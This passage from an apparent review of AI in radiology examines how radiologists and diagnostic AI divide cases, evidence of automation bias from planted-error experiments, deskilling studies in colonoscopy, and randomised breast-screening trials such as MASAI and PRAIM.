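Eight of the 11 radiologists became more accurate when they were told the AI's answer, and the average time per case fell from 46 seconds to 31. But as in the nodule example, the radiologists still did much worse than the AI alone. Being told its answer closed only about a third of the gap.

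Only the last arrangement supports the joint-accuracy claim. With a radiologist's input, the AI correctly identified 78 percent of tumours that would not light up, compared with 73 percent without it, and 91 percent of those that would, compared with 92 percent. The overall gain of 1.7 percentage points is well within the margin of error, with 95 percent ranges of 77.4 to 87.4 percent for the AI alone and 79.1 to 89.1 percent with the radiologist's input.

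Radiologists also had little practice at this task, because they normally look at the scan with dye and don't have to guess what it would show. The result is good news for anyone who wants to keep human knowledge in the process, but it reverses the usual roles, since the software determines how much the radiologist's opinion counts.

### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists use AI advice poorly, a hospital could stop giving it to them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if software used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction.

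They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated the AI as free. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding. They didn't know what a missed finding costs in dollars, so they repeated the calculation over a wide range of values.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51 percent of the total, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Radiologists do better than the AI when the probability it predicts is in the middle of the range. When that probability is close to zero, the AI alone does better than a radiologist who has seen the prediction. Splitting the cases this way would reduce errors and save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient, compared with having a radiologist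 read everything.

If radiologists were ideal Bayesians, the best system would instead show them the AI's prediction in most cases once a miss becomes expensive. At a cost of $10,000 per miss, the AI would still decide 21 percent of cases alone, because the radiologist would only agree with it. The recommendation to keep radiologists and AI apart therefore comes from the mistakes people make in using advice, and training that fixed those mistakes would change it.

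Radiologists and the AI were more accurate as a group when each took the cases they were better at, but not when both worked on the same case. This result supports the joint-accuracy claim for the first arrangement and counts against it for the second, which is what hospitals and vendors usually mean when they describe AI as an assistant.

In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) made the choice more precise by training a program to decide who should read an X-ray, based on the X-ray itself as well as the AI's prediction. They used data from the 159 radiologists in the first design, training the program on 259 X-rays and testing it on 65. Their score is 1 minus the gap between the final probability and the experts' answer, so higher is better. The cost of a radiologist is in the same units, so at a cost of 0.05, a radiologist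 is worth using only if she brings the answer at least 5 percentage points closer to the experts'.

| Cost of a radiologist | Lung opacity: share read by a radiologist | Lung opacity: score | Heart and central chest: share read by a radiologist | Heart and central chest: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 0.795 | 78% | 0.768 |
| 0.02 | 54% | 0.774 | 2% | 0.767 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.720 | 0% | 0.768 |
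| 0.10 | 0% | 0.697 | 0% | 0.768 |

Radiologists raised the score for lung opacity from 0.697 to 0.795. They added nothing for the heart and central chest, although the program used them for 78 percent of the X-rays when they were free. A hospital that asked only whether radiologists improve on the AI on average would miss this difference.

Even the gain on opacities may overstate what the radiologists contributed. This score gets worse when the AI's probabilities run too high, whereas the AUC measures only how well the AI ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Some of the 10-point gain could therefore come from radiologists lowering those probabilities, which a simple statistical correction might do without them. The exact shares in the table are also uncertain because the test set had only 65 X-rays.

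In July 2025, Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol turned the idea into a proposal for hospitals in an editorial in the journal Radiology, which argued for "role separation". Their starting point, according to Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, was that assistive AI doesn't always improve diagnosis. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists and AI should each be responsible for different parts of the workflow or different types of cases. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* calls the version closest to his experiment the case allocation model. In this model, the AI handles some clear and simple cases, radiologists take others, and the two share the rest.

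The proposal follows from the evidence on chest X-rays, but it needs better software than assistance does. A radiologist who reads every scan can, at least in principle, catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI handles a case alone, it has to be right without that check. Rajpurkar accepts that this requires more capable systems, saying "We're not there yet" in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. He expects the turning point to come when AI can handle the range of tasks that a senior medical resident does. Gemini 3 Pro's rough tie with trainees on Radiology's Last Exam falls well short of that standard.

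Dividing whole cases between AI and radiologists is also harder than dividing findings. Agarwal and colleagues considered one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show a dozen or more. Suppose an AI can safely decide each of 14 findings on 90 percent of X-rays. If its uncertainty about each finding were independent of the others, it could decide all 14 on only 23 percent of X-rays (0.9^14), and a radiologist would have to open the other 77 percent. In practice, uncertain findings tend to cluster in the same sick patients, so the AI could probably finish more than 23 percent of X-rays, but still far fewer than 90 percent.

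Breast screening has less of this problem because it looks for one disease. In the Swedish trial MASAI, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

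## What AI advice does to judgment and skill

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's good and bad effects on radiologists cancelled out on average across all cases. But hospitals keep a human checker for the cases where the software is wrong, so other researchers have deliberately given radiologists wrong advice to see what they do.

### Planted errors in mammograms

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice on a case one would have judged correctly alone. The best-known measurement of it in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from no sign of cancer to strong suspicion of it. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had invented the AI and chosen the categories. The first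 ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA, Dratsch said the team had expected wrong advice to sway newer radiologists but was surprised that it also swayed the experts.

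The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the help they got from right ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how these radiologists would have rated the 12 trick cases alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

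Radiologists also rejected about one in five of the correct suggestions. Over the 40 test cases, very experienced radiologists were right about 71 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 64 percent and inexperienced ones 62 percent. The invented AI was right 70 percent of the time, so only the most experienced group did better, on average, than someone who copied every suggestion would have.

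### When the software misses a cancer

AI can give wrong advice by flagging healthy tissue or by missing a tumour. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls acting on a wrong recommendation an error of commission, and failing to act because the AI gave no alert an error of omission.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, July 2026) describes a University of Nottingham experiment that tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers assessed 60 mammograms with and without one company's AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

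Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found ten (71 percent) without the AI and between five and six (39 percent) with it. Unlike the invented-AI experiment, this one compared assisted readings with unaided ones, so it shows that readers using the AI missed cancers they could have found alone.

Changes in eye movement explain only part of the drop in sensitivity. In these cases, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, a decrease of 6 percent, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Presumably the readers also looked directly at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had marked nothing there.

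False alarms did not reduce accuracy in this way. On the 14 mammograms where the AI had marked healthy tissue, median specificity was 21 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. One possible explanation for this odd improvement is that other harmless features in these images had worried readers when they worked alone, and readers were reassured, correctly in this case, when the AI did not mark them.

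*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Nine readers checked MRI scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, or bulges in the artery wall. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 23 percent of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63 percent without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent unremarkable either way.

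A radiologist can check an alarm by looking at the spot the software marked, but to check a scan the software cleared, she has to search the whole image, which is the work the software was meant to save her.

### One miss in 86

Suppose an AI with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity reads scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. It flags 90 of those patients along with 45 healthy ones, and it clears the other 865, including 10 who have the disease. A radiologist who reviews the flagged scans finds that one in three is a false alarm, which gives her good reason to stay sceptical, but if she reviews the cleared scans she finds only about one miss in every 86.

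Misses become much rarer if the disease is uncommon or the software is better.

| Patients with the disease | AI's sensitivity | Cleared scans per miss | Working days per miss, at 49 scans a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 86 | 2 |
| 10% | 99% | 856 | 17 |
| 0.4% | 90% | about 2,400 | 48 |
| 0.4% | 99% | about 23,700 | 483 |

*Specificity is 95 percent throughout. The radiologists in Davenport's study read about 49 examinations a day.*

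The 0.4 percent is roughly the rate of cancer in North American breast screening, according to Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Wolfe points out that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In the first example, disease is present in 10 percent of all scans but only 1.2 percent of those the AI has cleared, so checking the cleared scans is the kind of search people do badly.

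People also miss things they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 percent of the radiologists didn't notice it. Software that marks every kind of abnormality could help, but a person checking that software for an error nobody has described to her faces much the same problem.

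The Nottingham results suggest that, of the ten misses in the first example, a radiologist who searched as if working alone would catch about seven, and one who had seen the AI's all-clear would catch about four.

Catching even four of the ten sick patients the AI missed is worthwhile if the radiologist raises few false alarms among the 855 healthy patients it cleared. If she also kept all of the AI's correct flags, the two together would miss six of the 100 sick patients, while the AI alone or a radiologist with 90 percent sensitivity working alone would miss ten. Automation bias reduces the value of human checking but doesn't eliminate it at this level of AI accuracy.

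These rates may overstate how well checkers do in real hospitals. The invented AI was wrong in 30 percent of the test cases, and the Nottingham test set had 28 errors in 60 cases, so participants saw an error every two or three images. A radiologist who sees one every few weeks has less reason to stay alert and may catch a smaller share of errors.

### Errors in AI-drafted reports

A report drafted by AI could be harder to check than a mark on an image, because fluent prose can sound more certain than the evidence justifies. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

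In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard template or from a draft written by GPT-4. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. The finished reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with a draft, a difference that could be due to chance.

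The result is encouraging but is based on very little data. Only about 15 of the finished reports started from a draft with planted errors, and four of the seven authors worked for a radiology AI company. The display also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was real. That made an invented nodule easy to notice but didn't help readers notice one the draft had left out, the kind of error that hurt the Nottingham readers most.

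*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, examined 11,980 X-ray readings in which radiologists at Northwestern used AI drafts during live care. Reporting became 15.5 percent more efficient, and other radiologists' ratings of the reports' accuracy did not change. The average rating could have stayed the same even if the drafts led to a few serious errors, as long as they prevented about as many.

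In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists judged that 95.4 percent of the AI's chest X-ray reports had no critical error, compared with 97.0 percent of reports written by radiologists. Per 1,000 reports, 46 of the AI's and 30 of the radiologists' had a critical error. An editor could bring the AI's reports level with the radiologists' by correcting 16 of those 46, only about a third, without adding errors. But only about one draft in 22 would contain a critical error.

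### How bias and neglect fit together

The planted-error experiments seem to contradict the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found, partly because of which cases the researchers examined.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The radiologist can't tell which 70, so she switches to the AI's answer on a random half. She rejects 35 of the AI's correct answers, which looks like neglect of its advice, and accepts 15 of its wrong ones, which looks like bias toward it. She is right on 50 questions, but would have been right on 70 if she had always followed the AI. An experimenter who examined only the AI's errors would conclude that she trusts it too much, even though she would be right more often if she trusted it more.

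The experiments also gave different kinds of advice.

| Experiment | Form of the advice | The AI's errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | A probability for each finding | Natural | Too little weight on the AI, on average |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A single category | Planted in 12 of 40 cases | Most radiologists gave wrong answers after wrong advice |
| Taib and colleagues | Marks on the image, or none | 28 in a set of 60 cases | Misled by silence but not by false marks |

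A reader who sees a probability may adjust her estimate a little, whereas one who sees a category can adopt it as her answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) also cites research showing that automation bias grows as advice becomes harder to verify. That fits the difference between silence and false marks. It also fits the difference between beginners and experts, because an expert can judge a marked spot more easily.

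People can also become suspicious of machines. The same paper cites evidence that people penalise a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same error rate. Radiologists who have seen software make foolish mistakes may therefore ignore its good advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. In the paper's own experiment, however, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

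Radiologists are most likely to follow wrong advice when the AI gives a finished answer or flags nothing, when checking the advice takes a full search of the image, and when they have little experience. They are more likely to neglect right advice when they already have a firm opinion. Neither tendency is specific to AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, also summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference*, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy under either label, so a second human reader who saw the first one's opinion might be misled in the same way.

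### Remedies

Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. Agarwal and colleagues tested such scores in an experiment, in the form of probabilities. They did not help on average, but they were poorly calibrated.

Another common proposal is to have radiologists read the scan before they see the AI's answer. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan tested this in an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with an AI, and with the AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers secretly changed 30 percent of the AI's BI-RADS categories by one step.

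When radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the altered category in 65 of 180 readings, or 36 percent. Reading first barely helped, since they still changed a correct answer to match the altered category in 61 of 180 readings, or 34 percent. That figure may make reading first look more helpful than it was, because the 180 readings include some in which the radiologist's first answer was already wrong. If 86 percent of first answers were correct, as in the unaided readings of the unaltered cases, radiologists abandoned almost 40 percent of their correct answers.

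Having a radiologist read a scan before she sees the AI's output leaves a record of her own judgment, which a hospital could use to find out whether she improves on the AI's answers. But *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung-nodule studies, found that reading first and then reviewing the software's marks added about 78 seconds per case, while showing the marks from the start saved about 11 seconds. Neither change was statistically significant.

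Heatmaps looked more promising in Milan, where the share of altered categories that radiologists followed fell to 18 percent when the AI came first and 17 percent when it came second. But the radiologists used heatmaps only after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A larger fall among the least experienced, from 42 to 20 percent, is based on only two radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another experiment, in which clinicians given systematically biased predictions were right 61.7 percent of the time without an explanation and 63.9 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

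Another possible remedy is feedback on the AI's mistakes. Pesapane's team recommends teaching from cases where radiologists and the AI disagreed, but did not test this. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, wrote in an editorial on the Nottingham study that the most reliable solution is probably for each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of local cases. Such tests could detect a fault that appears after a software update without relying on a radiologist to notice it during routine work. They would also do part of the job that, under the oversight claim, belongs to the human reader.

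### A fall in detection in Poland

Deskilling means losing unaided ability after relying on a machine. Its most cited evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, not radiology. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes suspicious growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. The centres were part of a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date.

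The team measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 colonoscopies) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

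A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have distorted the comparison, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

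They reply that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which should have raised detection. But the later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones. After the team adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or over, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower, so the measured differences between patients don't explain the fall.

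In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, more than the 22.4 percent without it but less than the original 28.4 percent. AI may have made the doctors less attentive even while it was on, with its marks making up for only part of the loss. Or patients in the second period may simply have had fewer adenomas, and AI improved detection. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy stayed almost the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

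Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp in three months. The team attributes the fall to the doctors becoming less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the AI. That would be a lapse of attention, and attention might recover much faster than a lost skill.

### What later studies found

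A Norwegian trial tested whether the loss persists. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
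|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group showed no clear change after it stopped using AI, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

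*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, even though AI was still in use in the other rooms, just as it was still in use on other days in Poland. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI.

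Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had lost skill by relying on it. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals weakens that suggestion. It compared 42 randomly chosen facilities that received AI with 97 that did not, and the facilities with AI detected more adenomas (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Doctors at the facilities without AI could hardly have come to depend on it.

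In a December 2025 reply to letters about the Polish study, three of its researchers called it hypothesis-generating and said that better trials must determine whether the effect is real. That description fits the evidence so far, since one study found a loss and two found none.

Evidence from radiology is even scarcer. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study of a Swedish hospital, treats the extent of deskilling in radiology as an open question. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors found fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support, but that result, too, may reflect attention more than skill. A convincing test would measure how well the same radiologists perform without AI, before they start using it and at intervals over several years, and compare them with a similar group that never uses it.

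### Trainees who never learn

Relying on AI may cause experts to lose skills and prevent trainees from acquiring them. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls the second problem "never-skilling". Trainees learn by struggling with difficult cases and finding out why they were wrong, and software that supplies the answer may deprive them of that practice.

The Norwegian trial has the most relevant data, though it too studied colonoscopy. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better once it was off again than they had before using it. They had gained about 17 months of experience by then, so they might have improved even without AI. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may have had little left to learn. An earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees'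 detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies. The trial had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI, and some of the doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the final phase.

Keeping AI away from trainees would deny it to the people who gain the most from it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior doctors improve most when the AI is right and are also the most susceptible to its mistakes.

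Seeing the AI's answer can make trainees more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they often said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

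Most of the remedies for trainees are still proposals. Wu suggests that trainees interpret each image before seeing the AI's assessment, then compare the two, and that they study cases where the AI failed. The Milan experiment suggests that both experienced and inexperienced readers will often abandon a correct first reading, but a trainee who does so has still practised interpreting the image. In one of the letters about the Polish study, two Israeli gastroenterologists recommended regular sessions with the AI switched off.

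Residents can also use AI as a tutor. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) tested a GPT model that compares a resident's draft with the supervising radiologist's final report and generates feedback on the differences. In one example, the model flagged a mass in the resident's draft as missing from the supervisor's report. A reviewing radiologist disagreed, saying that the two reports contained the same findings in different words. A trainee would already need some skill to recognise that the feedback was mistaken.

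### Which skills can safely lapse?

Some loss of skill may be harmless. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. In radiology, Wu notes, CT and MRI already reduced the emphasis on some skills needed to interpret ordinary X-rays.

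van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilots. The Polish team's reply also turns to aviation, but cites research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying. The two uses of the example are compatible. Passengers are safer with autopilot on an ordinary flight, but they still need a pilot who can fly the plane when it fails. van de Sande and colleagues accept this and recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off.

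That practice gives some patients worse care so that doctors can look after later patients better. If AI accounts for the whole rise in polyp detection among inexperienced Norwegian doctors, from 31.9 to 39.5 percent, turning it off for a tenth of their colonoscopies would lower their overall detection rate by about 0.8 percentage points. As AI improves, each unaided reading gives up more accuracy.

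A skill can lapse safely if the software is reliable and some other safeguard covers its failures. CT made some X-ray skills less important by providing better images, and nobody relied on those skills to check the CT. But if a hospital relies on a radiologist to catch the cancers that AI misses on mammograms, she still needs the skill to read mammograms herself. The hospital can let that skill lapse only if it relies on another safeguard instead, such as Clauser's regular tests or a second program.

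Better AI makes errors rarer, and so easier for a human checker to overlook, and it gives the checker less unaided practice at finding them. There is solid experimental evidence of automation bias in radiology, but not of lasting deskilling. However, the endoscopists in Poland and Norway had all learned to work without AI, and many of today's radiologists also trained before they had it. Their successors will have learned with AI, and no study has yet followed such a group long enough to find out how well they read without it.

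## Randomised trials and national programmes in breast screening

Experiments with planted errors show how AI can mislead radiologists, but not whether patients in a working programme end up better or worse off. The best evidence on that comes from breast screening. Screening programmes invite healthy women for mammograms, and each mammogram is used to decide whether the woman needs more tests for cancer. Hundreds of thousands of women go through the same procedure, so even small differences between methods can be detected. If a woman is recalled for more tests and doctors suspect cancer, a tissue sample usually shows whether she has it, whereas the chest X-ray experiments had to rely on the opinions of other doctors.

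Later records also reveal some of the cancers that screening missed, because they include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists interpret every mammogram, so a programme can give one radiologist's work to AI and keep the other radiologist.

### The Swedish trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the largest completed randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which exclude 19 of the women.

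In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

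| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent). An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found an increase of about 20 percent, which is why both figures circulate.

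The number of readings fell by 44.2 percent. Double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, so this reduction leaves about 1,116. A radiologist still read every examination, and a second radiologist read about 116 of every 1,000.

Reading fewer screening mammograms saves only a small part of a radiologist's week. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* collected figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres for 2024 and found that these readings took up 9 percent of radiologists' working time, or the work of 6.5 full-time radiologists. If Norway cut its readings by 44 percent and each remaining one took as long as before, it would free about three full-time radiologists out of 71.

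### Is "12 percent fewer" a reduction?

MASAI was mainly meant to test whether removing the second reader would lead to more missed cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers set the limit beforehand at 20 percent more interval cancers.

The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. The 95 percent range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial narrowly met its test because the upper end of that range is below a 20 percent increase. It did not establish a reduction, because the range also includes no difference. Interval cancers are so rare that, by a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true reduction of 12 percent.

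Many reports left out that the difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that the AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately calls the difference nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and they are smaller than the counts for all interval cancers.

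The increase in cancers found at screening is much better established. The published sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. If most of those 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Without AI, most of the 76 would therefore probably have been found at the next screening round or later, and some perhaps never.

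Finding a cancer two years early can save a life, but some cancers would never have done harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. The European panel leans toward real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since a harmless, slow-growing tumour may well be small too. The next screening round should help clarify this, because if AI brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to study this.

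Most of the rise in sensitivity also comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78 percent.

### Which reader did the AI replace?

In the MASAI trial, AI replaced the second radiologist in most examinations, but a radiologist still read every one. Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post, in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI" because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. Her statement fits what the trial tested, but the trial also provides no evidence against replacement, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

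In MASAI, a radiologist with AI did at least as well as two radiologists, which is a demanding standard, but the trial can't settle the joint-accuracy claim because nobody knows how the software would have done by itself on these women. The trial also doesn't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the image. Lång's team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms to find out how it changed the radiologists' decisions.

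An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did include AI reading alone. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, so the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that the AI alone detected 246 of the 269 cancers that at least one of the three readers found. The published ratios imply about 251 for the two radiologists and 261 for one radiologist plus the AI.

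A radiologist paired with AI found about 15 more cancers than AI alone, or roughly one extra cancer for every 3,700 women. Compared with double reading, recalls fell by 4 percent with the pair and by 47 percent with AI alone, so adding the radiologist meant about 80 percent more recalls. The claim that the pair is more accurate than AI alone therefore holds here for sensitivity but not for specificity. Part of the difference may only reflect the AI's threshold, since a lower one might have let the AI find some of those 15 cancers alone.

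How the radiologist and the AI worked together probably matters too. They read separately, and either could raise a suspicion. This avoids the problem Agarwal and colleagues found with chest X-rays, where radiologists had to decide how much weight to give the AI's advice.

### Germany, where radiologists chose when to use it

PRAIM is far larger than MASAI but has a weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, the Berlin company that later received a certificate for autonomous reading, and Vara staff took part in the study. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

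Vara's software tagged 57 percent of examinations as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. The software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked only after a radiologist had called one of these examinations normal, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

The two radiologists reading each examination each chose between a viewer with AI and the usual one without it, so women were not assigned to either method. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The researchers learned during the study that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read all the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to the usual viewer for the rest. One reason was that, for much of the study, the AI viewer couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, a feature that helps with difficult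 cases.

This put too many easy cases in the AI group and too many cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with a statistical adjustment that accounted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the examination. The adjustment gave most weight to radiologists who used both viewers.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
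| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

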